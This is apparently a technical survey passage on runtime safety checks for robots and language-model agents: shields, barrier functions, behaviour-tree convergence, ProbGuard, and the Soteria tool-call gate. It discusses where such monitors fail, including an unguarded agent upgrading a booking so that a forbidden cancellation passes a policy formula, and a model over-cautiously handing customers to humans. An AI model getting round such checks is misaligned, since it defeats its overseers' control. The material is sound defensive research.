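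The basic Simplex design has a backup for danger, and the time condition adds one for a learned controller that is safe but useless. The tree also makes the design easier to change. In Lemma 2, the second child can be a single network or a subtree with a hundred nodes, so engineers can rewrite the whole mission without redoing the safety proof, as long as the new version respects the step length. They can also nest protected subtrees, for example with an altitude rule outside and a battery-charge rule inside. Each outer controller must then work from any state in which the inner ones may leave the machine.

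The lemma assumes a reactive Sequence and a controller that stops as soon as it stops receiving ticks, so the designer has to make sure that the software meets both assumptions. If a halt takes effect 0.2 seconds late, the drone needs 10 more feet of margin.

### Why the argument fails for tool calls

The lemma requires that the safe controller can recover from every state just outside S. Physics helps ensure this for the drone, which can't fall 500 feet in a tenth of a second. A tool call has no such limit. One call to `pay` can transfer the entire balance, and one shell command can delete every file.

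Capping the size of each payment does not solve the problem, because a payment of any size to an unapproved recipient violates the rule "no money ever goes to a recipient who is not on the approved list" as soon as the call finishes. One call takes the system from a permitted state to a forbidden one, with no margin in between where a safe controller could take over. No useful d exists, so the wrapper has to check each call before it runs.

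The argument does apply to the few software quantities that change in small steps. Suppose the assistant must never pay out more than 50,000 in a day and a gate limits each payment to 1,000. Once the day's total exceeds 49,000, the wrapper hands over to a safe controller that does nothing, so no more payments go out. This keeps the assistant within the daily limit, provided that it makes one payment at a time.

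For many other tasks, doing nothing is not safe and nobody has a trusted program that could take over. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop to a new server. It has redirected customers to the new address but has not yet copied the latest orders. If the wrapper stops it there, the shop may take payments for orders that the warehouse never receives. A safe controller would have to determine whether to finish the move or reverse it, which depends on what the agent has done so far. A program that could do this in every case could do most of the agent's job.

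*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) draws a similar contrast between shields and safe controllers, which usually guard continuous or reactive controllers against breaking formal constraints, and its own scheme, which reviews individual changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure. The gate can strictly enforce the review procedure, but confidence that a change is right is still probabilistic.

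### Partial substitutes

Large steps in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, are harmless as long as their effects stay inside it. The agent could move a copy of the shop first, so that a mistake wouldn't lose any orders. But applying the finished work to the real shop is again a single large step, and the copy may lack whatever causes problems there, such as customers placing orders during the move. A sandbox with web access also doesn't stop the agent from sending out customer data.

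Rollback comes closest to an emergency controller. The wrapper saves a snapshot before each risky call, and a trusted program restores it if a check fails. As in the lemma, the designer can then ask whether restoring works from every state that the agent can reach in one call. It doesn't if the agent's account can delete the snapshots. If the snapshots are on a separate machine that the agent can't access, restoring may work for files and databases, whatever the agent does to them, but it still can't undo a completed bank transfer or a leaked password. Restoring can also do damage, because it erases any orders that customers placed after the snapshot.

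With human approval, a person reviews irreversible calls before the agent makes them. This works only if the system can wait safely for an answer. An invoice can usually wait until the afternoon, but a half-moved shop can't, so the agent should ask before it starts the move. Human approval also doesn't replace a safe controller, because rejecting the next step does not repair the previous ones.

Another arrangement lets the agent act while a person watches and intervenes when necessary. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports that the US Air Force is testing AI-capable F-16s with this kind of supervision. The supervisor is then the safety monitor and has to notice the problem and react within the margin. A test pilot watching a single aircraft may manage this, but a clerk can't when an assistant completes a payment in under a second. For calls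 like these, the wrapper has to wait for the person's answer before it acts, and the designer has to specify what happens if no answer comes. An invoice can stay unpaid, but an agent repairing a failed server needs a tested fallback, such as switching to a standby machine.

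## Shields that compute which actions leave a safe way on

Sprague and Ögren's emergency controller can rescue a machine only from certain states, which the designer has to identify. For a shield, a program calculates such states from a model of the environment. The shield then checks whether the agent will still have some way to stay safe after a proposed action, whereas most hand-written preconditions check whether the current state looks acceptable.

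### A robot too far from its charger

Suppose a robot has 5 units of charge and is 3 time steps from its charger. Each time step uses 1 unit, even if the robot stands still. At the charger it can refill from any level, including zero. The safety property is that the battery never runs empty away from the charger.

An obvious precondition for exploring is "battery above zero". It permits a step that leaves the robot 4 steps from the charger with 4 units of battery, and then another that leaves it 5 steps away with 3 units. The condition still holds, but even if the robot turns back immediately, it will stop two steps short of the charger.

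A program can find the safe states by elimination. It starts with every state that does not violate the safety property. In each round, it removes the states from which every action leads to a forbidden or removed state.

- Round 1 removes 1 unit at a distance of 2 or more, because the next step empties the battery before the robot arrives. One unit at a distance of 1 survives.
- Round 2 removes 2 units at a distance of 3 or more, because every action from there leaves 1 unit at a distance of at least 2, which round 1 removed.

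| Charge | Distances kept at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | any | up to 1 | up to 1 | up to 1 |
| 2 | any | any | up to 2 | up to 2 |
| 3 | any | any | any | up to 3 |

If the battery holds 5 units, the program reaches a fixed point after five rounds, meaning that a sixth changes nothing. The remaining states have charge ≥ distance, so the shield permits one step away from the charger and blocks the second.

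A designer can write the computed set into a behaviour tree, but the tree has to apply it to the state after the action. If it tests "charge ≥ distance" on the present state, the test passes with 4 units at a distance of 4, and the robot takes the step that strands it. A step away lowers the charge by one and raises the distance by one, so the precondition needs a margin of two:

Fallback(Sequence(charge ≥ distance + 2, explore), go to charger)

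If the tree ticks once per step, it now acts as a shield, whatever the learned policy inside "explore" does. The margin serves the same purpose as the emergency controller's limit on step size. The tree is slightly stricter than a shield that checks each proposed action. With 4 units of charge at a distance of 3, the tree sends the robot home even though standing still for one step would be safe. The second branch is essential because a robot that only stops exploring will run out of charge where it stands.

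Refusing a payment never sends money to an unapproved recipient, so the payments assistant's gate for that rule is already a shield, and looking further ahead adds nothing. Rules with deadlines do require looking ahead. Suppose the account holds 10,000 and the company must pay 8,000 in salaries on Friday. The check "balance covers the payment" would allow a 3,000 invoice on Thursday, leaving too little for the salaries. A shield would allow a payment only if the remaining balance still covered what is due.

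### Solving a game against the environment

Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 for ordinary control software. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learned agents. Its method has four steps.

1. The designers write a coarse model of the environment, which specifies what the agent may observe after each action. It has to include everything the environment can really do, but it needs no probabilities.
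2. They write the safety property in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always" and "in the next step". A program turns it into an automaton that tracks whether an execution has violated the property.
3. The program combines the model and the automaton into a game. In each round, the environment picks an observation and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the execution violates the property.
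4. The program solves the game by elimination, as in the battery example. The remaining states form the winning region W.

In game state g, after observation o, the shield allows the actions

{a : δ(g, o, a) ∈ W}

where δ gives the next game state. A preemptive shield gives the agent this list before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it with a safe action if it is not on the list, so it also works with an agent that has finished training.

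The guarantee holds because the execution starts in W, every allowed action leads to another state in W, and every state in W has at least one allowed action for each observation the model permits. The agent therefore never reaches a violation and never runs out of allowed actions. The shield blocks an action only if some behaviour that the model permits could force a violation afterwards.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The level must stay above 0 and below 100. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve above level 93. At 94, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100, but a precondition that only tested whether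 the tank was full would still allow the valve to open.

Every shield computation time that Alshiekh and colleagues report is two seconds or less, including those for a simulated car and two small grid worlds. The shielded car never crashed during training, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end. The shield has to stay on after training, because an agent whose unsafe choices were always corrected may keep making them.

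### From a list of states to a margin

A robot arm has continuous positions and speeds, so a program can't cross its states off a list. Control engineers instead give every state x a number:

V(x) = min[ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) ]

Here l(x) measures how far the present state is from failure, and is positive when the state is acceptable. The function f(x, u) gives the next state after action u. The maximum selects the best available action, and the minimum is needed because one failure anywhere on a path makes the whole path unsafe. V(x) is the smallest margin along the best path from x, and the robot can stay safe if V(x) is positive. The formula assumes that f is known exactly. If people or wind can affect the next state, the calculation also has to take the worst case over their possible effects.

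For the battery robot, let l be the charge, with the charger counting as 5.

| State | l | V |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units, distance 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 units, distance 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 units, distance 5 | 3 | 0 |

In the last row the present state still looks comfortable, but every path ends with an empty battery.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so a program starts with a guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. This need not converge. Rietz and colleagues, who use such estimates to protect task progress, therefore use a discounted version:

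V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min[ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) ]

For γ below 1 the updates converge, and as γ approaches 1 the solution approaches the original V.

Even this is usually too expensive for a whole robot arm. A control barrier function avoids the calculation, because the designer writes down a function h that is positive in safe states and proves that it has the right property. As Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) define it in *VLPSA*, some action must always be available for which

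dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Suppose h is the distance to a wall and α(h) = 2h. The robot may then approach at 2 m/s from one metre away, but at only 0.2 m/s from ten centimetres. A safety filter based on h changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping to this limit.

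A valid h can be hard to find. Distance alone works only if the robot can change its speed almost instantly. A heavy robot with weak brakes needs an h that also accounts for its braking distance, or it may reach a state where no action is permitted.

### Safety filters around large robot policies

Since late 2025, several groups have put such filters around π0.5, the robot policy from the smoothie example. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to identify the most dangerous obstacle, then encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in separate ellipsoids and keeps the two apart. The filter's calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds per step. The paper proves that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system has identified the right one and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the obstacle and the gripper.

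In simulation, 68.9% of the filtered runs had no collisions. Hu and colleagues blame the collisions on misidentified or badly located obstacles, and on parts of the arm that the filter does not cover. When Wilkinson and colleagues reran the filter with the correct obstacle supplied, still only 73.0% of runs had no collisions. This suggests that misidentification was not the main problem, although they also counted collisions differently.

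Their own filter covers the whole arm and any object in the gripper. It marks the occupied cells in a three-dimensional grid and solves Poisson's equation to get a smooth function that is zero on obstacle surfaces and positive in free space. The filter enforces the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object. A one-centimetre grid over the whole workspace would take 262 milliseconds per update, while a coarse grid with a fine one around the task takes 8.5 milliseconds. With this filter, 91.2% of runs were free of collisions, compared with 76.7% when it left out the held object. The remaining collisions came from obstacles the cameras did not capture, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a simulator quirk that disturbed the arm's movement.

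Moving obstacles are also difficult to handle because a vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found that one small part of the π0.5 policy reliably indicates which object the robot is reaching for. Their filter treats everything else as an obstacle and updates the positions 20 times a second. If it finds no safe action, the robot stops. With moving obstacles, collisions occurred in 76% of runs without a filter, 71% with a filter that recorded positions only at the start, and 27% with continuous updates. Park and colleagues simplify the barrier condition and describe the result as a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

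The table shows averages over four groups of simulated tasks. The tests differ too much for a comparison between rows.

| Filter | Obstacles | Collision-free runs, without and with filter | Task success, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Fixed | 17.1%, 68.9% | 57.8%, 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Fixed | 23.1%, 91.2% | 49.1%, 55.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 23.8%, 73.1% | 69.4%, 69.1% |

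Filtering can raise task success, because a collision often knocks over something the robot needs, but it can also lower success. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested π0.5 on a real arm with an obstacle in the direct path in every run. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

| Training demonstrations | Filter | Collision-free | Sponge in basket | Drawer closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
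| Direct paths | No | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Direct paths | Yes | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths | Yes | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| Paths around obstacles | Yes | 100% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but it pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations had not covered, and from there the policy rarely finished the task. The arm could still move safely, but the policy had not learned a safe way to complete the task. Using more varied demonstrations, without increasing their number, largely solved this. The filter was still needed, because without it the retrained policies collided in 20% to 35% of runs, and in 50% to 65% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

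### When no action is certain to be safe

A strict shield must account for every outcome its model permits, however unlikely. Suppose each of the battery robot's steps has a 5% chance of using 2 units of charge instead of 1. In the worst case, the robot needs 6 units to get home from 3 steps away, so with only 5 it has no guaranteed way home.

A probabilistic shield calculates the highest achievable probability of staying safe after each action, often over a limited number of steps, and blocks actions below a threshold. If the robot turns back now, it fails only if all three steps use 2 units, which has a probability of about 0.01%. If it first takes a step away, all five steps have to go normally, and the probability of that is 0.95⁵, or 77%. A shield with a 99% threshold therefore blocks the step away, and the robot turns back.

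This guarantee weakens over many decisions because small risks add up. If the robot makes a hundred decisions, each with an independent 1% risk of failure, it avoids failure only 37% of the time. The designer also needs correct probabilities, whereas for a strict shield the designer only needs to know which outcomes are possible.

For a language-model agent, nobody can write down such a model by hand. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns one from recorded runs. The designers choose a few predicates, such as "stove on", "agent in kitchen" and "away for longer than the limit". Each combination of true and false values is a state, and the system counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. In one example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on in the next step 31 times out of 184. ProbGuard uses these frequencies to calculate the probability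 that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with gpt-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
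| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at 0.9 prevents most unsafe runs, mainly because it keeps the agent from doing most of its work. The warning balances safety and task completion better, but the agent can ignore it, so it enforces nothing. Dantas and colleagues cite this setting's 65% reduction in unsafe behaviour as evidence that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety, which seems to overstate what the result shows.

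False alarms are another drawback. In driving simulations with a threshold of 0.3, the system raised no alarms on safe runs, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a violation, but the system also raised an alarm on every safe run.

ProbGuard has a statistical guarantee about the error of its estimates, given enough data. For the household tasks, it would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs per model, but Wang and colleagues used 30, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models they tested. The guarantee also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, which is false if the predicates leave out something relevant from earlier in the run.

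ProbGuard estimates what a particular agent will probably do, whereas a shield computes whether a safe continuation exists. If an agent usually forgets to switch off the stove, its score is low even when switching it off would be easy. If a developer replaces the language model, the frequencies observed with the old one may no longer apply, but a shield's guarantee still holds because it does not depend on the agent.

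### Wrong models, hidden states and too many states

A shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model permits. If an ageing battery uses 1.5 units per step, a robot with 4 units left and 4 steps to go will not get home, although the shield classifies its state as safe. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, once the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won and the shield allows every action from then on. A designer would do better to treat such an observation as an alarm and hand over to a safe controller.

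Designers usually respond by making the model pessimistic, which restricts the agent more. If the designer assumes that each step uses 2 units, the battery robot can't explore at all from its starting position. Another option is to learn the model during operation, as in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), but a learned model can't reliably rule out dangers that have not yet appeared in the data. Alshiekh and colleagues concede that their method needs an approximate model, but argue that this is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

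A shield also depends on correct information about the current state. If the battery gauge may read one unit too high, the designer can make the shield allow only actions that are safe for every charge compatible with the reading. With a reading of 5 at a distance of 3, the shield then no longer permits a step away, because the robot might arrive at a distance of 4 with only 3 units of charge. This works for errors of known size. It doesn't help with an obstacle that no sensor has detected, unless the shield treats all unseen space as occupied, which may leave the robot hardly able to move.

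The third difficulty is the number of states. An arm with seven joints and 100 positions per joint has 10¹⁴ states, even before the model includes speeds. One way to reduce the number is to leave out whatever the safety property doesn't depend on, as the water-tank model does with the heater's energy use. Another is to divide the problem. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) computes a separate shield for each agent, using assumptions about the other agents that their own shields guarantee. This works only if the safety property can be divided in the same way.

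When safety values cannot be calculated exactly, a neural network can learn them from data, including camera images. It can also cover hazards that are hard to put into a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports 80% safe success on a real robot arm, compared with 38% for a filter that intervenes only at the last moment. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a single filter that adapts to a constraint stated in words. Learned filters like these can look ahead, but the safety proof no longer applies unless someone can bound the network's errors.

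## Whether checks on single actions add up to a guarantee for the whole task

Checking preconditions before each action does not guarantee that a robot will finish its task. The warehouse robot in Rietz and colleagues' work has to fetch an item and put it down at a goal. If its learned moving policy drives well but sometimes opens the gripper on the way, the condition "have item" fails, the tree passes control to the grasping policy, and the robot picks the item up. The moving policy then takes over and may drop it again. The robot could repeat this cycle and never deliver the item, even though every policy runs only when its preconditions hold and a precondition check would block none of them.

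When Rietz and colleagues trained the policies without taking the behaviour tree into account, the robot lost the item in 55% of 1,000 test runs, losing it 1,211 times in total.

If every payment in a task follows a rule such as "never pay an unapproved recipient", the whole task follows it too. But passing the check on each action doesn't guarantee that the task gets finished, because one action can undo the work of another.

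### Regions and the order between them

The warehouse tree works like this one:

Sequence(safe from forklift, Fallback(item placed, Sequence(have item, at goal, place), Sequence(have item, move to goal), Sequence(near item, grasp), move to item))

The last steps of the task are on the left, so control should pass from right to left as the work advances. To state when it does, Rietz and colleagues use two kinds of region. The influence region I of a node contains the states in which the node can affect what the tree does. It follows from the shape of the tree:

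- For the root, I contains every state.
- A leftmost child has the same I as its parent.
- For any other child of a Sequence, I is I(b) ∩ Succ(b), where b is the sibling directly to its left.
- For any other child of a Fallback, I is I(b) ∩ Fail(b).

The operating region of node i is the part of its influence region in which it returns Running:

Ω_i = I_i ∩ Run(i)

The tree executes that node's policy in these states. The warehouse regions are listed below, with the leaves numbered in the intended order. In all of these regions, the forklift is at a safe distance and the item is not yet placed.

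| Number | Action | Operating region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move to item | No item in the gripper, item not near |
| 2 | Grasp | No item in the gripper, item near |
| 3 | Move to goal | Item in the gripper, robot not at the goal |
| 4 | Place | Item in the gripper, robot at the goal |

The convergence set of action i contains its own region, all later ones, and the states S₀ in which the whole tree returns Success:

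C_i = Ω_i ∪ Ω_{i+1} ∪ … ∪ Ω_n ∪ S₀

(The general formula in the paper leaves out Ω_i, but its warehouse example includes it. It has to be there, because the policy starts in Ω_i.)

The theorem, which Rietz and colleagues take from Ögren and Sprague, guarantees that the tree reaches S₀ in finite time if every action's policy meets two conditions. The policy must keep its convergence set C_i invariant, meaning it never takes the state out of C_i. It must also take the state out of its operating region within some fixed time.

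When policy i leaves Ω_i, the state is still in C_i, so it is either in a later region or in S₀. The number of the active policy can therefore only rise, and there are four policies. If their time limits are 60, 10, 60 and 5 seconds, the robot finishes within the sum, 135 seconds.

The theorem explains the failure with the dropped item. While the robot moves to the goal, it is allowed only in Ω₃, Ω₄ or S₀. Dropping the item takes it back to Ω₁ or Ω₂, which are outside C₃. The same moving policy is barely restricted on the way to the item, because C₁ contains all four regions. The placing policy is the most restricted, because C₄ contains only Ω₄ and S₀.

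Finding the order is often easy. In a tree built backwards from its goal, numbering the leaves from left to right gives the order. Designing policies that keep the sets invariant is harder. No convergence set contains a state in which the forklift is too close, so the robot would have to keep clear of it whatever the driver does.

*Continuous-Time Behavior Trees as Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2021) expresses the same idea as a graph, with an arrow wherever control can pass from one region to another. Roughly, the tree converges if the graph has no cycles and every path ends in success. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) also covers some trees whose graphs have cycles, by merging regions that control can move back and forth between.

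The 2023 paper also shows why learned policies make a guarantee difficult. It defines each policy's domain of attraction as a set of states from which the policy reaches its goal in finite time without leaving the set. Outside that set, the state may move into any neighbouring region. For a neural network, the domain may be empty. The graph then needs arrows from the network's region to all its neighbours, including earlier ones, so there may be no ordering of the regions on which to base a proof.

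### Penalties for undoing earlier work

One response is to train policies to respect the order. *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning* (Kartašev, Salér and Ögren, 2021) does this for an agent in Minecraft, using an action's active constraint conditions. These are the conditions, other than the action's own preconditions, that must return Success for the action to run.

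When the hungry agent chases a cow, for example, it must stay safe from fire and hostile creatures and keep its sword. It doesn't have to keep the materials for the sword, which are no longer needed once the sword exists. If a policy ignores these conditions and there is a fire between the agent and the cow, the agent walks towards the fire, the tree makes it retreat, and it walks towards the fire again.

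Kartašev and colleagues trained two policies, one for chasing the cow and one for defeating a hostile creature. The standard reward was 1,000 points for reaching the postcondition and a small deduction for every other step. They compared this with three alternatives: penalising the policy for breaking an active constraint condition, ending the training episode when that happened, and doing both. Ending the episode imitates the tree, which would take control from the policy at that point. The table shows the share of 1,000 test episodes with at least one violation, and the average number of steps to finish.

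| Training | Start near a hostile creature | Start hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition only | 20.8%, 446 steps | 100%, 952 steps |
| Penalty | 5.6%, 422 steps | 18.6%, 303 steps |
| End of episode | 3.4%, 437 steps | 1.1%, 184 steps |
| Both | 2.9%, 460 steps | 0.0%, 176 steps |

Near the hostile creature, fewer violations hardly saved any time, because an agent that touches fire can simply step out of it. In the hungry scenario, the standard policy spent 790 of its 952 steps in violation. (The table of results names fire as the broken condition here too, but the paper explains the delay by fights with the hostile creature.)

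A penalty changes how likely a policy is to take each action, but every action remains available. Even the best result, no violations in 1,000 episodes, is compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.3%. The same training still left violations in the other scenario.

### Removing the actions that undo it

Rietz and colleagues go further and take the harmful actions away. For each convergence set C_i, a neural network learns a value Q_i(x, u), which estimates whether the robot can still remain in C_i after taking action u in state x. It learns this from the same kind of equation as the safety margin V that shields use. The policy may then choose only from

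{u : Q_i(x, u) ≥ 0}

They call this a progress constraint. They train the policies in the order of the task, and each estimator learns from data collected while training the earlier policies. The first policy has no predecessor, so its estimator learned from 5 million recorded steps of an unconstrained robot. Training the policy itself took 100 million steps.

Like a shield, the estimator accounts for an action's later effects. In a small simulation, a point has to reach a goal without entering an unsafe area or getting caught on a slope next to it, where its actions have no effect. Stepping onto the slope breaks no condition, but the point then slides into the unsafe area. The estimator learned to rule out the slope as well. An unconstrained policy got stuck in a loop, where it repeatedly entered the unsafe area and the tree's safety policy drove it out. A policy trained with penalties solved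 the task, but it needed about a million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the constrained policy.

The warehouse test is much larger, with 6,250 possible actions at each step. Rietz and colleagues also tried adding the constraints only after training.

| Training | Constraints at run time | Success | Timeout | Runs in which the robot lost the item | Runs in which the forklift came too close |
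|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 78% | 3% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| Standard | Yes | 44% | 31% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| Penalties | No | 83% | 1% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Penalties | Yes | 82% | 1% | 1.1% | 27.3% |
| With constraints | Yes | 93% | 0% | 0.0% | 19.3% |

In the second row, adding constraints to a finished policy nearly stopped the robot from losing the item, but success fell from 78% to 44%. For instance, a placing policy might have learned to drop the item from too great a height, and it has no other way to finish once the constraint rules that out. The filters around large robot policies caused the same problem. In terms of the theorem, the constraint helps with invariance but does nothing to make a policy leave its region in time.

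The theorem's guarantee does not apply even to the last row, because it requires exact invariance and the estimator is a network fitted to the states seen in training. In an unfamiliar state, the estimator may allow an action that drops the item. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that the data may be insufficient. The forklift also came too close in 19.3% of runs, so the convergence sets were not invariant. Most of those runs still succeeded, but the 93% is a test result for one simulated warehouse, and the theorem doesn't explain it.

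### Chaining contracts

Programmers have an older way to combine guarantees about single steps. A contract {P} A {Q} states that if precondition P holds when A starts, postcondition Q holds when A ends. Contracts can be chained:

from {P} A {Q} and {R} B {S}, where Q implies R, it follows that {P} A, then B {S}.

The cup robot's grasping action ends with "cup in gripper", which driving to the table requires. Placing the cup also requires "cup in gripper", so the chain breaks at that step if the contract for driving guarantees only "robot at table". The driving contract must also guarantee that the cup stays in the gripper, which is the active constraint condition again. A contract that lists only what an action achieves is therefore too weak for a chain.

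Software tools are easier in this respect. A tool that looks up an invoice changes nothing, and a database query can often confirm what other tools have changed.

### A verified plan for a tool-using agent

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies contract chaining to language-model agents. It gives each tool a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs, and expresses company policy as formulas about the sequence of tool calls. One formula requires the agent, before cancelling any flight booking, to check that the passenger has not flown any part of it.

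Before the agent calls any tool, a language model writes a plan as a graph. Each step makes at most one tool call, and conditions such as "booked within the last 24 hours" determine which step comes next. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks three things.

- Every call satisfies its precondition. If Σ describes what the plan has established before a step, g is the condition for taking that step and P is the tool's precondition, then Σ and g together must imply P. After the call, the tool's postcondition becomes part of the next Σ, so one tool's postcondition can supply the next tool's precondition.
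- The plan can't get stuck, because at every step short of the end at least one way forward is open.
- Every path through the plan satisfies the policy formulas.

Plans must not contain cycles, so an agent that follows the plan must eventually reach an end point, although one permitted end point is "request denied". The ban on cycles serves the same purpose as the numbering of regions in the convergence theorem.

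If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. If no attempt passes every check, the system uses the best partly verified plan. The agent treats the plan as guidance and may depart from it, so a gate called SpecMonitor also tests every call against the preconditions and formulas before it runs. (A strict mode allows only the calls in a fully verified plan.)

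The paper is inconsistent about whether a conforming run must satisfy the postconditions. The main text requires every call to satisfy its contract, which includes postconditions, but the formal definition in the appendix requires only the policy formulas and the preconditions. The proof about the plan assumes that calling a tool when its precondition holds always achieves its postcondition.

At run time, SpecMonitor tests the postcondition, but only after the call. If the test fails, the system aborts the run, because a proof that relied on the contract is no longer valid. The test misses errors that the contract doesn't cover. The paper's example postcondition for a payment tool is that it returns a confirmation ID. A faulty tool could still return one after paying a supplier twice.

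### What Soteria achieved

He and colleagues tested four models, all since superseded, on 207 tasks from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long multi-step tasks. Success means completing a task without breaking any formula. They compared their method with an agent with no guard, a guard that uses a language model to check each call, and two rule-based monitors.

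| Model and benchmark | Success, best alternative | Success, Soteria | Completed with no guard, violations ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 50.0% | 60.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 20.2% | 35.1% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 2.3% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 56.0% | 88.0% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 46.5% | 90.4% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 18.6% | 30.2% |

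Soteria had no violations with any model. It also helped reduce excessive caution. Without a guard, Opus often looked up everything it needed for a retail exchange and then passed the customer to a human. With Soteria, the plan specified which change to make. On Toolathlon, however, Opus completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it.

The absence of violations comes mainly from the gate, because proving that a plan is correct does not stop an agent from ignoring it. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, there were 13 violations with an unverified plan and 10 with a verified one. Adding reusable, pre-verified parts of plans left 12, and adding SpecMonitor left none.

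Soteria's gain in success is less certain for the smaller model. In five runs on the airline tasks, with three planning attempts instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the better of the two rule-based monitors averaged 48.0%. Their confidence intervals overlapped.

"No violations" also means only that the agent violated none of 98 particular formulas, which the gate itself enforces. He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added others while examining the results. One of their examples suggests that a formula can miss a breach of the policy. An unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it, which the policy does not permit. But the cancellation formula accepts any earlier lookup that shows business class, so an agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and ran the check for flown flights would seem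 to satisfy it. The payments assistant that approves its own payees is a similar case.

Some formulas require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A gate can't enforce these by blocking a call, so SpecMonitor checks them when the task ends. (Why such requirements resist enforcement is a question for the general theory.)

### Checking every possible run of a tree

A model checker explores every state a system can reach and either confirms a property or produces a run that violates it. BehaVerify, a tool by Serbinowska and colleagues, translates a behaviour tree, together with a model of its environment and the required properties, into input for the model checker nuXmv.

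The obvious translation treats each visit to a node as a separate step, so one tick of a 100-node tree can take over 100 steps. BehaVerify calculates the result of a whole tick and makes it a single transition. This loses no information, because the tree determines the order in which nodes run within a tick, and any free choices remain as alternative outcomes of the transition. The table shows the time to check one property on an artificial tree as its size grows.

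| Nodes | One transition per tick | One step per node visit |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 0.06 s | 4.62 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s |
| 519 | 0.24 s | Over 5 minutes |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | Over 5 minutes |

A property in a different temporal logic took 154 seconds to check on the largest tree. These figures make large trees look easier to check than they are, since the artificial tree has very few variables. Checking a simple height limit on a realistic drone tree with just over 30 nodes took 87 seconds, because position, height and battery level give the tree millions of reachable states. After Serbinowska and colleagues rewrote the tree without memory nodes, the same check took half a second.

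The original version of that drone tree came from a paper on another verification tool. BehaVerify found an error in it that the earlier paper's checks did not cover. The drone is supposed to land whenever its battery is critical. If the battery is low, the tree starts a navigation action under a Sequence with memory. If the battery then becomes critical, the Sequence resumes the navigation without ticking the battery checks to its left, and the drone does not land. Serbinowska and colleagues had to recreate the tree in a slightly different notation, but they attribute the flaw to the tree itself.

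### A neural network inside the proof

BehaVerify can also include a neural network as a leaf. In the main test, a network steers a drone on a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles. Its input is the positions of the drone and the goal, four whole numbers from 0 to 9, so there are only 10,000 possible inputs. BehaVerify runs the network on all of them and stores the outputs in a table, so the model checker doesn't need to analyse the network's 1,000 neurons.

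Serbinowska and colleagues checked two networks, one with 100% accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95%. Both passed the safety check, so neither ever flies the drone into an obstacle. Only the first passed the check that the drone always reaches a goal that is not itself an obstacle. For the second, the model checker found a run in which every command is harmless but the drone stops and never moves on. Errors on 1 in 2,000 training examples were enough to keep the task from ever finishing.

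### Monitors that the tree can act on

A designer can also have the tree detect lack of progress while it runs. The monitors that Colledanchise and colleagues built for their service robot only report violations. In one test, a person with a joypad kept steering the robot away from its charger until the battery fell below 20%. The monitor detected the violation, but nothing in the system responded to it.

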